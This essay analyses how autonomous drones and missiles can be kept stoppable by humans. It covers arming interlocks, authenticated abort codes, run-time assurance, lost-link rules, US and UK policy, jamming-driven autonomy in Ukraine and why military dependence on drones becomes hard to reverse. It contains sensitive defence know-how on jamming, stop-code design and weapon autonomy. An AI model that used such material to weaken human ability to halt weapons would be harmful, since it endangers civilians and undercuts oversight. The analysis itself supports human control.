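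**Arming interlocks.** An interlock physically or electronically prevents a warhead from exploding until certain conditions hold. American design standards for fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead, require at least two independent safety features. One might respond to the acceleration of launch and another to airflow in flight, so that a munition dropped in a warehouse stays safe. A designer can also require that the operator's permission be current. If the operator's heartbeat signals stop, the permission lapses and the warhead disarms without anyone sending a command. Trains use a similar device, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go of a handle or pedal.

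**Independent flight termination.** Test ranges have long required rockets to carry a termination system that is separate from the guidance computer. It has its own receiver and battery, and it can cut the engine or break up the vehicle. Such a system might have helped with the Reaper that the Air Force shot down in 2009, although the cause of that failure is not public. A drone's termination system would need the same separation, because a receiver that draws power from the main battery will fail when that battery does. Someone must also check what is below, since a drone with its engine cut may fall on a house.

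**Authenticated abort commands.** The control station attaches a short code to each command, which it calculates from the message, a secret key and a number that increases with each command. The weapon does the same calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. The changing number prevents an enemy from recording an abort command and replaying it later. Designers can give the abort command its own key and share it with more control stations, because anyone who steals it can stop weapons but cannot start an attack. Some weapons already let operators call off a strike late. The American company AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" feature for its Switchblade, a small drone that explodes on its target.

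**Run-time assurance.** Modern flight software may include neural networks, whose behaviour nobody can test in every situation. Run-time assurance puts a simple monitor between that complex controller and the drone's control surfaces, along with a simple backup controller that engineers can test thoroughly. Together they define a safe set, S, of permitted positions, heights, speeds and times. Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the drone. It then predicts the path the drone would follow if the backup took over from there. The rule is:

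- If the whole predicted path stays inside S, use the complex controller's command.
- Otherwise, use the backup controller's command.

The prediction has to include the backup's manoeuvre, because a drone can be inside its boundary but too close to turn in time. A drone that flies at speed v and banks at angle θ turns in a circle of radius v² / (g × tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, the radius is about 92 metres. If the drone is heading straight for the boundary and takes one second to respond, the backup must take over at least 120 metres before the drone reaches it. At twice the speed, the drone needs about 430 metres.

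If the drone starts from a position where the backup could keep it safe, the rule keeps this true after every command. The complex controller then cannot take the drone out of the safe set, however unpredictable it is. This guarantee holds only if the sensors and the prediction are accurate and the backup works.

The US Air Force has used a similar idea in F-16 fighters since 2014. The aircraft's computer compares its predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system has saved pilots who lost consciousness in hard turns. Those rescues are good evidence that a simple program can take over a fast aircraft at the right moment.

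The evidence doesn't extend to choosing targets. A monitor can measure height, position and time, but no simple measurement distinguishes an ambulance from an army truck. If engineers gave the monitor a neural network to recognise ambulances, it would become another complex program that nobody can fully test. Run-time assurance can therefore keep a weapon within a set area and height range and stop it attacking after a set time, but it cannot reliably prevent the weapon from choosing the wrong target within those limits.

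### A weapon that loses its link at minute 12

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one with a 20-minute window and a square search area three kilometres on each side. It flies at 30 metres per second, chooses its own targets, and follows the cautious design in the table. Its link fails at minute 12.

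1. At 12:00 the last heartbeat arrives. The munition doesn't yet know that anything is wrong, and it may still begin an attack.
2. At 12:10 it enters the hold state. The operator's permission lapses, the interlock makes the warhead safe, and the munition climbs to look for a signal.
3. At 14:00 it gives up waiting and flies to a disposal point that the commander chose before launch, on open ground inside the search area. Crossing the square from corner to corner takes less than two and a half minutes, so it should arrive by 16:30.
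4. On arrival it comes down with its warhead safe. Until then, the run-time monitor keeps it within the boundary.
5. At 20:00, if the munition is still in the air because something has gone wrong, an independent timer cuts the motor and keeps the warhead safe.

This design leaves about ten seconds in which the munition could start an attack that nobody can call off. A dive already under way when the link fails would need its own rule, because breaking off might send the munition into something near the target. The designers would have to decide how late in the dive the munition should still break off.

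An armed force might prefer a munition that keeps searching for targets until minute 20, partly because an enemy could otherwise defeat it by jamming the link. With that design, the period in which commanders cannot stop the munition grows from ten seconds to eight minutes. In eight minutes it can fly more than 14 kilometres, enough to cross its search area several times. If headquarters learned at minute 13 that a column of refugees had entered the area, it could not stop the munition.

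Yet the second munition also finishes within its time and area limits, so the Pentagon could approve it under the 2023 directive. The commander's remaining control lies in the choices made before launch. If the commander had set a 14-minute window, the period when the munition could not be stopped would have been two minutes.

If the munition had been semi-autonomous, the 2012 rule on lost links would have allowed it to continue attacking a tank that the operator selected at minute 11, but not to look for another tank once the link was gone.

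### Do the rules bind anyone?

Critics point out that the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for itself and can make exceptions. When military need is urgent, senior officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the special reviews of autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that limit, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the services buy or modify these weapons.

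A waiver removes the review at which senior officials would check that a weapon meets the directive's rules on time, area and deactivation. The rules still apply, because they come under a different part of the directive. But if a weapon were rushed into a war, there could be less chance that somebody would notice a missing stop control before troops used it.

Congress has begun to ask for more information. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted section on notification of waivers under the directive. The public knows much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review.

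A recent survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its less formal guidelines. The GAO asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, which date from 2021. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

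The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which are set out in a memo and carry less weight than a directive. Still, the answers on monitoring are worrying for anyone who relies on a stop order, because an operator has to notice a fault before stopping the system.

Defence officials could reply that armed forces already run dangerous equipment under rules they wrote themselves. The forces have their own reasons to enforce these rules, since a drone that ignores its crew can kill friendly troops and wastes an expensive aircraft. A timer or interlock also works the same way whether a statute or a memo requires it. Self-imposed rules therefore have some value, but they don't help much when a commander is losing a battle and the stop control makes the weapon less effective,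 because the people who want an exception then work for the people who can grant it. A law such as the Coons-Reed bill would make such exceptions harder to get, at least for the United States.

### Human judgment and the loop

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Critics correctly object that the text does not put a "human in the loop". That phrase does not appear in it, and much of the directive describes how to approve weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. But a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

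NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine reportedly adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", while warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true if the official was describing current practice, but the directive does not guarantee that this practice will continue.

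The Coons-Reed bill would not settle what "appropriate" means either. It sorts autonomous weapons into two levels of human judgment based on how dangerous a failure would be. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to life, and level 2 covers those that pose moderate or high risk. The definitions do not specify how much a person must know, decide or do at each level.

People who defend the current wording can answer that a human in the loop does not make a weapon stoppable, since a person who launches a fire-and-forget missile cannot stop it afterwards. Requiring a working stop control and strict limits would do more to keep the power to stop a weapon than requiring somebody to press a button at the start. The directive's weakness is that it lets the Pentagon count judgment before launch as enough, even for a weapon that nobody can reach once it is launched.

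S. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on the ethics of autonomous systems, developed the idea of judgment before launch in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Many campaigners and diplomats call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase that usually suggests a person who can follow and influence an attack. Those who prefer "meaningful human command" point out that some operations move too fast for anyone to do this, and others so slowly that nobody could concentrate throughout. A commander can still be responsible for such an operation by deciding in advance what the weapon may do.

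Devitt bases the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, a document in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would use it to record decisions about an autonomous weapon before it deploys, after careful thought that combat rarely allows. For the 20-minute munition, the directive could list the permitted targets, the search area and the conditions that end the mission, and carry the responsible officer's signature.

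This fits how armed forces already work. A general does not control every soldier, and an officer who orders an artillery barrage is accountable for it without steering the shells. It also fits NSPM-11, which places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

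The comparison with medicine is limited because a munition detects only what its designers equipped it to detect. Doctors following a patient's instructions can see that the patient's condition has changed, and soldiers can notice that a building has filled with civilians and hold their fire. An advance order is therefore much safer when it expires quickly and includes instructions for a lost link. Before launching the 20-minute munition, the officer who signs the order would have to decide whether, if the link is lost at minute 12, it should come down soon afterward or keep searching for targets for eight more minutes with no way to call it back.

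## The case that a stop control is a weakness in war

An enemy with a jammer can bring down any munition designed to come down when it loses its link. Some ministers, officers and weapons makers therefore think that a weapon that waits for its operator's signal, or aborts its mission without it, will lose to a weapon that does neither.

### What an enemy can do with the link

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequency a receiver is using, so that it can't pick out the real signal. The jammer is usually closer to the drone than the operator is, which gives it an advantage because the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise arrives 400 times stronger than the operator's signal. Hills and buildings also block more of the operator's signal as the drone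 descends. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, when the operator has the best view of what the drone is about to hit.

Jamming blocks the abort command to a drone that attacks unless told to stop, and it ends the attack of a drone that needs continuous permission. A designer has to choose which failure to accept, and an army short of soldiers will be reluctant to choose the second, which wastes its drones.

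The control link can also expose the operator. An enemy with receivers in two places can measure the direction of a transmission from each and find the operator where the two lines cross. This danger is serious because Russia's Rubicon unit hunts Ukrainian drone crews. A drone without a control link has no link to jam and, as Hindustan Times points out, does not reveal its operator's location.

An enemy who learned to imitate the stop signal would have a better weapon than a jammer, because he could ground many drones at once without shooting at any of them.

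Finally, a rival might not accept such limits. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that a force that keeps a person at the "decide" step can never act faster than that person. If the other side lets its machines decide, human review becomes "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Its main evidence comes from cyber attacks, where the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and the first attack using it fell below one day in 2026. A drone that takes several minutes to reach its target leaves a person more time to think.

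Air defence is a better military example. According to The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine, the makers of the Octopus interceptor designed it to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. In a mass attack, more people could die if the interceptor had to wait for approval than if it fired within fractions of a second. This is a reason not to require approval for every shot, but someone could still have the power to call an interceptor off, as a sailor does with a ship's automatic gun.

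### How jamming produced last-mile autonomy

Russia and Ukraine have found several ways around jamming. One is to control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't block. Russia was the first to do this on a large scale. The operator keeps full control, including the power to turn the drone away, but the drone has to carry the reel and can't fly further than the cable reaches, and the cable can snag or break.

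Ukraine has put more effort into onboard software. With last-mile autonomy, the operator finds a target through the drone's camera and marks it on the screen. The software tracks the target and steers the drone towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the software keeps tracking the target and completes the attack. Both armies now use this routinely.

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology companies, say that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry has an interest in reporting success, and the starting number may have been small. Part of the rise could also come from flying more of these drones rather than from a higher hit rate.

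The ministry also ran large trials in September. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At 90 km/h a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, so if jamming began just after the lock, nobody could call off the attack in that time. The ministry says a person decides whether to use the technology.

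The equipment is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that adds a camera and target lock to another maker's drone. The company claims that the module costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. At $150, that percentage is right only for drones that cost about $750 to $1,500. The cheapest attack drones cost about $400, so the module would add more than a third to their price.

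Locking on at 500 metres doesn't help much with a target 100 km behind the front, because the link may fail long before the drone gets there. One solution is to choose the target before launch. Reuters' *On the ground with Ukraine’s drone forces targeting Russia’s battlefield rear* describes soldiers using a laptop to program a target into each drone. This works better for a fixed target, such as an ammunition depot, than for a moving lorry. To hit supply vehicles, Ukraine sends its Hornet drones towards a rough area, where their software finds targets. Nick Brown, a weapons expert quoted by Teslova (2026) in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of them at areas more than 100 miles away. In the Hornet's case, jamming has led to a weapon that finds its own targets beyond the reach of an ordinary radio stop order.

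### What giving up costs

Suppose a drone hits its target 60 per cent of the time when its link holds, and the enemy jams 70 per cent of flights. If the drone aborts whenever it loses the link, only the other 30 per cent of flights can succeed, and its chance of a hit falls to 18 per cent. An army that sends 1,000 of these drones gets 180 hits. A rival with otherwise identical drones that ignore jamming gets 600 from the same number. To match that, the first army would need more than 3,300 drones.

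This is a strong argument against aborting on every lost link. It is much weaker against a rule that lets the drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen, but not look for a new target. Let *s* be the share of jammed flights in which the operator had marked a target before the link failed. If the software then hits as often as a pilot would, the chance of a hit is:

0.6 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)

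| Share of jammed flights with a target already chosen (*s*) | Chance of a hit | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same as aborting on every lost link) | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

If half the jammed flights already have a target, the rule recovers half the hits that jamming would otherwise prevent, and the hit rate a little more than doubles. That increase is near the bottom of the range The Fourth Law claims for its module. If the software were only half as accurate as a pilot, the chance of a hit would be about 0.29, still well above the 0.18 without the rule.

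The value of *s* depends on where the jamming starts. A vehicle-mounted jammer with a range of 300 metres cannot stop a drone that locks on at 500 metres. If jammers cover several kilometres, many drones will lose their links before anyone has marked a target, and the pressure to let drones search for targets on their own will return. The Ukrainian commander in the Reuters report expects this kind of contest: "Once we find the technology, they work against it."

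Armed forces have accepted this rule for decades, because a fire-and-forget missile also finishes an attack that a person chose. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, gave Schneider the example of a missile that homes in on an enemy radar, which might be on top of a school or a hospital (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*). The person's earlier choice limits what the weapon targets, but that choice can still be a bad one.

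The calculation also counts only hits on the right target. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility instead hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed the theory that jamming confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is plausible. Jamming can still corrupt the navigation of a drone that keeps flying after losing its link, and its operators then cannot correct it.

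### The British and NATO debate

Al Carns argued for fewer limits as Britain's armed forces minister in late May 2026, after a drone industry summit in Riga. He said in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". His reason was that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". He added that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

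Carns said this was consistent with British policy, and it may be. The 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Two years later, Britain told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. A government could argue that setting a search area and a list of targets before launch is enough involvement for the context. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, calls the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly. The group's director, Chris Cole, expects faster targeting to kill more civilians.

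Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She warned that removing them could put significant pressure on the legal rules on responsibility and the protection of civilians. Britain had already begun reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February.

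Andy Burnham's government has since increased Britain's interest in these weapons. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, whose battlefield data it can use to train its own military AI. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They warn that fast investment could undermine security unless the government also pays for safeguards such as mandatory testing.

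Other NATO countries are having the same argument. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer in charge of modernising the alliance's forces, told reporters that if allies "slow everything down" they will certainly lose the war (reported in French in Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*). He was talking about developing military AI in general, so the remark does not show that he opposes stop controls. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, stressed the need for human control over AI-aided decisions in a speech on 23 November, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. A senior American special operations officer was also cautious, saying in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) that troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

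*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a War on the Rocks article about software that helps choose targets, accepts that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. But it argues that they should redesign that oversight and agree now which judgments to leave to people.

Carns's argument about adversaries supports letting a missile find its own target when a person can't do so in time, but it doesn't support leaving out a receiver for an abort command.

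### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

American officers made a similar argument about nuclear missiles decades earlier. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, refused to fit its operational missiles with the remote-controlled explosives that test missiles usually carried. It feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. General Thomas Power, who led the command, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon.

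Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, reopened the question in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised, in a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, to make every effort to destroy a missile launched by mistake or render it harmless. Yet he reported that the United States had fielded nothing that could do this. He searched archives and asked former senior officials, but could not find even an official study of the idea.

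Frankel's proposed system would detect a launch and report it to a control centre, where someone with the authority to launch would decide whether to abort. Satellites would relay a coded signal to the missile, and the target country would be told what was happening. Frankel calculated that the satellite transmitter needed no more than 12 watts. He thought disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method but not enough on its own, because the target country had to see that the warhead was gone before it decided whether to retaliate. He therefore proposed destroying it in space, with ordinary explosives or a very small nuclear explosion. A cruise missile could instead disarm itself, turn towards an ocean and climb high enough for radar to detect it.

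Most of his article deals with the fear that an enemy would obtain the code. Each missile would hold its own random 32-bit number, so an enemy who intercepted one would learn nothing about the others. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, and if the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about one chance in 43 million. The military would change the codes regularly and could split each one between several centres, so that a spy at one centre could not steal a whole code.

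That still left some risk of espionage, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Frankel proposed a "disable code", a signal that leaders could send to switch off the destruct mechanism permanently once they had made an irreversible decision to attack. After that, neither an enemy who had stolen the destruct code nor a president who had changed his mind could use it.

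Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were very uncomfortable with the idea of destroying missiles after launch, mainly because the extra equipment could make the missiles less reliable. He also considered whether a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles in the belief that he could destroy them later, but thought the record of the previous 40 years made this unlikely. A drone commander faces a less extreme temptation more often, because a dependable abort makes it easier to launch at a doubtful target. If the enemy then jams the link, the abort command can't get through and the attack goes ahead.

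The argument continued long after his article. In an exchange published by the Arms Control Association, the physicist Frank von Hippel wrote that there was "not a single system" to deal with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. A critic objected that von Hippel had given no evidence.

### What the safeguards cost

The fear of a stolen code makes more sense for nuclear missiles than for small drones. A country that lost its missiles to a stolen code could lose its ability to deter an attack, whereas a stolen code that works on only one $400 drone puts only that drone at risk. But drones, unlike Frankel's missiles, regularly fall into enemy hands. Ukrainian investigators could read the software from the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July because it was unencrypted. If a whole fleet shared one secret key, the enemy could recover it from a single wreck and stop every drone.

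Giving every drone its own key avoids this, but somebody has to issue the keys and deliver them to every control station that might need them. Carns said that 12,000 drones had flown within 24 hours during one recent battle in Ukraine, according to UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit*. With that many keys, some mistakes are almost certain, and a drone with the wrong key will reject a genuine stop order. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

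A one-way stop code prevents an enemy who captures a drone and takes it apart from learning how to stop others. The control station picks a long random number as the code and puts it through a mathematical function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The drone stores only the result. When it receives a code, it does the same calculation and disarms if the results match. At the 160 bits per second that Frankel assumed for his satellite link, a 128-bit code takes 0.8 seconds to send, so stopping 50 drones one after another with separate codes takes 40 seconds. A single code for the whole group would be faster, but an enemy who stole it from headquarters could stop all 50.

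The stop control that best withstands jamming is one that needs no signal, such as a timer that makes the weapon harmless after 20 minutes. The drone can also carry a receiver that only listens for a stop code, which reveals nothing about the operator until someone sends the code. But if jamming blocks the code, the commander has to wait for the timer, and the timer also makes any attack that needs 21 minutes fail. If the timer ended one in ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance of a hit in the middle case would fall from 0.39 to 0.35. An army would then need about 17 drones to match ten from a rival that accepted no limits.

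When an attack is aborted, a rich country can afford to lose a drone that costs a few hundred dollars, and a large reusable aircraft can usually fly home and try again. The loss is greatest for an expensive weapon that can attack only once, such as a long-range cruise missile, so commanders will have the strongest reason to want the stop control removed from weapons of that kind.

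## The case that integration is hard to reverse

A stop control is of little use to an army that would lose the battle by using it, even if the control works every time. People who make this argument can accept that the engineering is perfect, with an abort receiver on each drone that nobody can jam. If drones do most of a force's scouting and killing, a general who switches them off has to hold the front with whatever infantry and artillery remain. The army may have given up any better choice years earlier, when it disbanded the units that used to do the drones' work.

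### Collingridge's dilemma and a rule for withdrawal

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change or stop it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason for the delay: by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it and obstruct control.

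Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of putting a mistaken decision right. For an armed force, that cost has two parts, the price of a replacement and the fighting power the force goes without until the replacement is ready. The force will withdraw a system only if:

H > R + (L × t)

Here H is the harm that withdrawal would avoid, R is the replacement cost, L is the capability lost each month, and t is the number of months before the replacement is ready. The table gives invented figures for an army after one year of using a drone system and after ten years.

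| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost (R) | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Capability lost per month (L) | $10 million | $60 million |
| Months until the replacement is ready (t) | 6 | 36 |
| Total cost of withdrawing | $260 million | $3.66 billion |

Suppose the drones have a hidden flaw that will eventually do $1 billion of harm. In year 1, the army thinks the flaw is 10 per cent likely to exist, so it expects $100 million of harm and keeps the drones. It would withdraw them if it thought the flaw more than 26 per cent likely. By year 10, a series of accidents has proved that the flaw exists, but the army still keeps the drones because withdrawing them would now cost $3.66 billion, more than the $1 billion of harm.

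Nobody can put all this in dollars. H includes only the harm that decision-makers care about, so a government that gives little weight to foreign civilians will keep a weapon that kills many of them. The rule predicts what a force will do, which may differ from what it ought to do.

### Why early choices last

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. It shows that early chance events can lock an economy into one technology, even if it isn't the best one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it.

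*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) presents an earlier version of the model, in which two kinds of buyer with opposite preferences arrive in random order. It can be adapted to an army in which one brigade at a time replaces its old scout vehicles with either drones or new crewed vehicles. Half the brigades fight in open country and rate drones at 10 points and crewed vehicles at 8. The other half fight in forests and rate drones at 8 and crewed vehicles at 10. An option gains half a point for each brigade that has already chosen it, because spare parts get cheaper and instructors gain experience.

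At first each brigade follows its own preference. A forest brigade prefers crewed vehicles by two points, but drones gain half a point for each brigade by which they lead, so it will choose drones once they are five brigades ahead. From then on every brigade chooses drones and the lead keeps growing. Crewed vehicles had the same chance of winning, and on average one side gets five ahead after 25 choices.

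When drones are five ahead, a bonus of just over half a point would persuade the next forest brigade to buy crewed vehicles. When drones are 25 ahead, the bonus would have to exceed 10.5 points, which is more than the brigade originally thought crewed vehicles were worth.

Political scientists have applied the same idea to institutions. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argued that some courses of action, once begun, "can be almost impossible to reverse". Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists the four features of politics that Pierson thought made this likely, and armed forces have all of them. Results depend on many people acting together, so one brigade gains little by giving up drones alone. Institutions are dense, which means that a change of equipment also requires changes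 to budgets, manuals and training courses. People with authority can use it to get more, as the head of a new drone command could when services compete for money. Politics is also complex and opaque, and after a lost battle officers can argue for years over whether the drones, the plan or the weather was to blame.

### How dependence builds up

Armed forces lose skills that nobody practises. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, and brought the lessons back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could interfere with the satellites. That skill was fairly easy to recover, but a disbanded unit is much harder to rebuild. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Army to reduce its crewed attack helicopter formations and add swarms of cheap drones. If a later secretary wanted the helicopters back, the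 Army could buy them, but a squadron also needs commanders and instructors with ten or more years of experience. Money does little to shorten the time it takes to gain that experience, so *t* goes up.

A military can begin to lose human skills before the machines are ready to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in human skills, and so make the automation more necessary. A recruit who expects drones to replace helicopter crews, for example, has a reason to choose another career.

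Doctrine and force structure mainly raise *L*. Once planners trust drones to watch and defend a stretch of front, they can put fewer soldiers there. Ukraine was already short of infantry when it gave positions to ground robots, but an army that cut its infantry because it had robots would create the same shortage itself.

Withdrawing a drone that is connected to other systems also causes problems for people who never chose to use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge becomes more valuable to each railway as more connecting lines use it. Data formats work the same way. NATO's aircraft and ships exchange positions and targets over Link 16, a radio standard from the Cold War, and an air force that dropped it would lose much of its ability to fight alongside its allies.

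*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for joining data from all the services and using AI to organise the data and speed up commanders' decisions. An extended version includes key allies, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and control. If a program deep in this network proved unsafe, the Pentagon might have to rebuild and retest connections that several countries and its nuclear commanders rely on, which would raise both *R* and *t*.

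Cancellation fees can raise *R*, but closed production lines for the old equipment may raise it more. Production of the F-22 fighter ended in 2011. When Congress asked about restarting it, the Air Force estimated in 2017 that it would have to spend about $10 billion before paying for any aircraft. If drones took enough orders from crewed aircraft, more production lines would close, and each closure would raise the cost of going back. Money already spent on drones should not affect the decision, because withdrawal can't recover it, but a politician who scrapped them would still have to explain the waste to voters. At the target price, 150 of the Air Force's new uncrewed jets would cost $4.5 billion.

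People whose careers and budgets depend on a system will defend it. Even the US Army's small, short-lived drone battalion in Europe had defenders in Congress, though the Army still closed it. A four-star command with its own budget and specialist careers would have many more defenders, and they would supply much of the expert advice on whether drones are safe. That could delay a decision and also lower H, because the people best placed to report harm would have reasons to play it down.

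The speed these systems provide is harder to give up. Ukraine's Avengers software can reportedly identify 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment in a week. If an analyst had to watch an hour of video to find each one, matching that would take 300 analysts working 40-hour weeks. Ukraine could probably find 300 people, but they might not reach the footage of a missile launcher until long after it had driven away, so they would replace only part of what the software provided. Analysts who stopped searching video themselves could also lose the skill, a form of what *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls enfeeblement.

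Headquarters also adjust their plans to what the software can do. Collingridge described a similar "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners built power stations in case demand grew, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and the resulting growth in demand seemed to prove the planners right. An army that can process 12,000 detections a week will plan operations that depend on that many, and its staff will then report that they can't manage with fewer.

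### The rival who keeps his drones

Even a government that could afford to withdraw its drones may fear doing so while an enemy keeps its own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on people for defence could fall behind those that give more power to AI, so every country is under pressure to adopt it. Collingridge thought competition also led states to focus on getting more out of the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

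In the year 10 example, withdrawal costs $3.66 billion, most of it from 36 months of weakness at $60 million a month. If the rival withdrew its drones too and the monthly loss fell to $10 million, the total would be $1.86 billion. If the drones were doing $2 billion of harm to each side, both would be better off withdrawing together, but neither would withdraw alone. Each would also be tempted to cheat, since a country that secretly kept its drones would face an enemy without any.

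This is the best argument against one country giving up its systems alone. It is less convincing as an argument that nobody can ever give them up, because rivals have sometimes agreed to disarm together. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear arms control eliminated whole classes of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles under a 1987 treaty, but both kept many other nuclear missiles, so *L* was small. Inspectors could also examine the missiles, whereas Fujimoto and Benz say there is no comparable way to verify AI systems. Small drones pose a further problem because a country could build a new fleet in months.

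Another weakness of the race argument is that a force often does not need the same weapon as its enemy. An army under attack from drones needs jammers, guns and interceptors more urgently than attack drones of its own. If it withdrew an attack drone that chose the wrong targets, it could keep its interceptors. Fear of a rival is therefore a much stronger reason to keep unmanned weapons in general than to keep any particular one.

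### The argument applied to military AI

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that governments should decide how much autonomy to allow before they field weapons that exceed that limit, because deployment makes going back "much harder". They thought then that autonomous weapons were not yet core to any country's defence but might take a more central role within five to ten years. Drones in general became central to Ukraine's defence sooner than that, but people still steer most of them for most of the flight.

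The same researchers advise governments not to field combat formations made up entirely of autonomous weapons. Their main reason is that wars become politically easier to start when fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. Following this advice would also slow entrenchment, since a mixed unit still has soldiers who know how to fight.

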